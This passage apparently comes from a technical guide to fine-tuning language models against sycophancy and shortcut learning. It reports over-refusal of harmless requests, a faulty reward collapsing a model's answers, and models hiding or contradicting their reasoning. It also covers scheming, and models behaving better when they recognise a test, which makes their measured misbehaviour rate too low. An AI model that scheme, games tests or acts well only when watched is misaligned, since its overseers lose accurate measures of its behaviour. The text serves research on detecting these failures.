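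The wording of the trained refusals can cause the same side effect. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the responses to the harmful requests. They then tested the model on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

| Trained response to harmful requests | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
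|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Stock refusal alone | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 2% and 4% | 44% and 46% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then reasons | 2% and 2% | 55% and 55% |
| Reasons alone | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

A polite opening with no refusal in it did nearly as much damage as the stock refusal. The problem therefore seems to be the fixed opening itself, which the model can learn to associate with words common in harmful requests. To test this, Kim and Kim used the stock refusal only in responses to training requests that contained a particular word. The other responses gave only reasons. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as where to shoot a good photo, compared with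 88% when no training response included the refusal. Its answers to questions with most of the other test words hardly changed.

The model trained on reasons alone did slightly worse on one set of harmful prompts, answering 6% of them instead of 2%. On four tests with jailbreaks, it did about as well as the model trained on refusals with reasons.

*Rethinking harmless refusals when fine-tuning foundation models* (2024) compares polite refusals with explicit rebuttals, in which the model tells the user what is wrong with the request. In role-playing exercises designed to bring out bad behaviour, rebuttals were significantly better at stopping it from continuing in later turns. They also nearly eliminated cases in which the model either wrote ethical-sounding reasoning and then behaved unethically, or stopped showing its reasoning.

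This comparison measures behaviour later in the same conversation, so a model may only be staying consistent with the rebuttal in its context. It is weaker evidence about how a model trained on rebuttals would behave in a new conversation. Still, both studies suggest that responses addressing the particular request work better than a formula that would fit any request.

### Blocking a concept during training

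Developers can also try to control what a model learns without changing the examples. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 for this purpose. The developer finds directions in the activations that represent an unwanted concept and removes them throughout training. If the columns of *U* are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, an activation vector *h* becomes

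*h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*.

The gradient passes through the same operation, so training can't reduce the loss by making the model use the concept more. The developer stops removing the directions after training.

*Inoculation Adapters* compares concept ablation with several other methods in nine set-ups, each with training data that showed one wanted and one unwanted trait. In one set-up, the answers gave dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the aim was to teach the model to answer in French without causing broader misalignment. On average, concept ablation offered a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best methods, although the uncertainty was large. It did slightly better than inoculation prompting when no prompt could bring out the unwanted trait.

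These experiments tested whether the method stops a model from learning a new fault. The method is probably a poor way to remove an old one. In the linear model, blocking a feature has the same effect as leaving the cue out of the training data, so the old shortcut would remain when the block is removed. A more promising use might be to block a general tendency to contradict people while the model trains on counterexamples to sycophancy, but none of the nine set-ups resembles this.

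### Finding where the repair breaks down

A developer whose counterexamples have failed should start with the training prompts and move away from them one step at a time:

1. **Trained inputs.** Run the exact training prompts again and grade the responses that the model writes.
2. **Paraphrases.** Reword the prompts and change names and numbers, but keep the layout and the cue.
3. **The same cue in a new format.** Move the user's opinion to the end, ask for a free answer instead of a multiple choice, or put the request in a longer conversation.
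4. **A new setting.** Test other subjects, other forms of pressure and agent tasks.
5. **A brief retraining.** Fine-tune a copy on a small amount of harmless data, then repeat the earlier tests. In a separate copy, count how many examples of the old behaviour it takes to bring the fault back.

The order matters because the meaning of each result depends on the ones before it.

The developer also needs the unrepaired model's results for comparison. Every test should include the same questions without the cue, and controls in which the user is right. A score that counts only changed answers can be badly misleading. In one run of the SmolLM study, reinforcement learning with a faulty reward made the model give the same answer to every question. Its answers no longer depended on the user's opinion, so under the training prompt its sycophancy score improved by 24 percentage points, while its accuracy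 with the opinion present fell by 25 points.

The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern, though a model can have several of these problems at once.

| Result | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on trained prompts, and is also wrong without the cue | It can't judge the claim or firmly believes the wrong answer | Ask several times without the cue | Drop these examples, or first teach the facts through documents |
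| Fails on trained prompts, but is right without the cue | The counterexamples have too little effect on training | Track their loss separately, and count how many prompts brought out the fault before training | Train on them for longer, and replace prompts that the model already handled well |
| Passes trained prompts, fails paraphrases | It memorised the prompts | Change one name or number in a trained prompt | Add new examples instead of repeating old ones |
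| Passes paraphrases, fails in a new format | It learned a shared feature of the format | Change one feature at a time | Vary that feature in the training data |
| Passes in new formats, fails in a new setting | The training covered too few situations | Remove the cue in the new setting to check that the model can do the task | Cover more settings, or train on reasons and documents |
| Passes until a harmless retraining | The old mechanism was dormant | Retrain a similar model that never had the fault | Keep counterexamples in later training, or try connectivity-based fine-tuning |
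| Loses the fault, fails the controls | It overcorrected | Use the same cue with true and false claims | Add controls to the training data |
| Loses the fault, writes something else that is bad | A penalty moved probability to another response | Read the responses instead of relying on one score | Train on the model's own good responses |

Some remedies are better tested than others. Experiments support adding controls and varying the training data, but connectivity-based fine-tuning has mainly worked on small image classifiers.

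### An invented case

Suppose a developer trains a model on 2,000 counterexamples in which a professor endorses a false claim and then asks about it, and then tests the model on 200 prompts of each kind. All the rates are invented. The first four rows show how often the model agrees with a false claim, and the last shows how often it disputes a correct one.

| Test | Before | First repair | Opinion moved in half the examples | Code reviews added | Controls added |
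|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompts | 80% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Paraphrases | 78% | 4% | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| New format | 76% | 51% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Code review | 70% | 58% | 33% | 5% | 7% |
| Correct claims | 3% | 4% | 5% | 21% | 6% |

After the first repair, the difference between 2% and 4% could easily be chance, so the model seems to handle paraphrases. It first clearly fails on the new format, which puts the opinion after the claim, leaves out the professor's name and asks for a free answer. The developer changes these features back one at a time. Moving the opinion back to the front lowers the rate to 5%, while the other two changes make little difference.

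The developer then moves the opinion to the end in half of the training examples. This fixes the failures in the new format and also cuts the failure rate in code reviews, where a programmer insists that faulty code is correct, from 58% to 33%. The position of the opinion therefore caused some of the failures that had seemed to come from the setting. If the developer had started by adding code reviews with the opinion at the front, they might have missed the position problem.

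The model finds 96% of the bugs when the programmer gives no opinion. Since it can already find them, the developer adds 300 code reviews in which the programmer is wrong. After training on them, the model catches nearly all of these errors but also disputes 21% of correct claims. Adding 300 reviews of correct code reduces that to 6%.

Finally, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on 1,000 ordinary chats. The copy's failure rate in code reviews rises from 7% to 18%. A similar model that never had the fault fails 4% of the time after training on the same chats, so some of the old behaviour was probably dormant. If the developer plans to train the model again, the new data should include some of the counterexamples.

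### Higher scores with more reliance on the shortcut

*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) shows that a shortcut can still work on a new dataset, although developers often test repairs on new datasets because they assume it won't. The study covers models that answer questions by finding the answer in a passage. It measures how much each model relied on seven cues, including the distance between the answer and the nearest word from the question.

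For each cue, they split the test questions into two groups according to the cue's value and compared the model's accuracy on them. For sycophancy, the equivalent would be

reliance = accuracy when the user is right − accuracy when the user is wrong.

One method for reducing reliance on shortcuts makes a model less confident on training examples that the shortcut cue alone can solve. Using it against the distance cue raised the average score on three other datasets by 2.8 points, but it also raised reliance on the cue by 1.1 points. A different method reduced reliance the most on average but lowered scores on the other datasets by 5.3 points. A developer who compared the methods only by their scores on the other datasets would have picked the wrong one.

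The likely reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on the other datasets often relied on the same cues, and a model trained on the trivia dataset TriviaQA relied more heavily on all of them.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen with sycophancy. Suppose the user is right in 80% of the questions in a new dataset.

| | Accuracy when the user is right | Accuracy when the user is wrong | Overall accuracy | Reliance |
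|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 85% | 65% | 81% | 20 points |
| After | 95% | 45% | 85% | 50 points |

The overall score has improved because the model follows users more, and most of them are right.

The gap in accuracy between the easier and harder groups can shrink because the model got worse on the easier group, so Mikula and colleagues also report accuracy on the harder one. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in difficulty, which they estimated from the gap in people's answers.

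### Good behaviour only in tests

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied how to train models not to scheme, which means secretly pursuing goals that their developers don't want. The training greatly reduced covert misbehaviour in their tests. But the trained models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced misbehaviour.

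Let *r* be the share of test prompts that the model recognises as tests. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

*r* × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *r*) × (rate when it doesn't).

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If training raises the share of tests it recognises from 10% to 60% and changes nothing else, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 18.2% to 9.2%. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the model could still misbehave 20% of the time.

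This is especially likely to mislead a developer who writes the counterexamples and the tests in the same way, because training may teach the model what a test looks like. The developer can compare the transcripts in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. If the unwanted behaviour is much rarer when the model mentions a test, this suggests that the overall rate is too low. The rate in the other transcripts is a better guide, but it may also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The developer can also build tests from real user requests and make them harder to recognise, or check a sample of the model's work after release.
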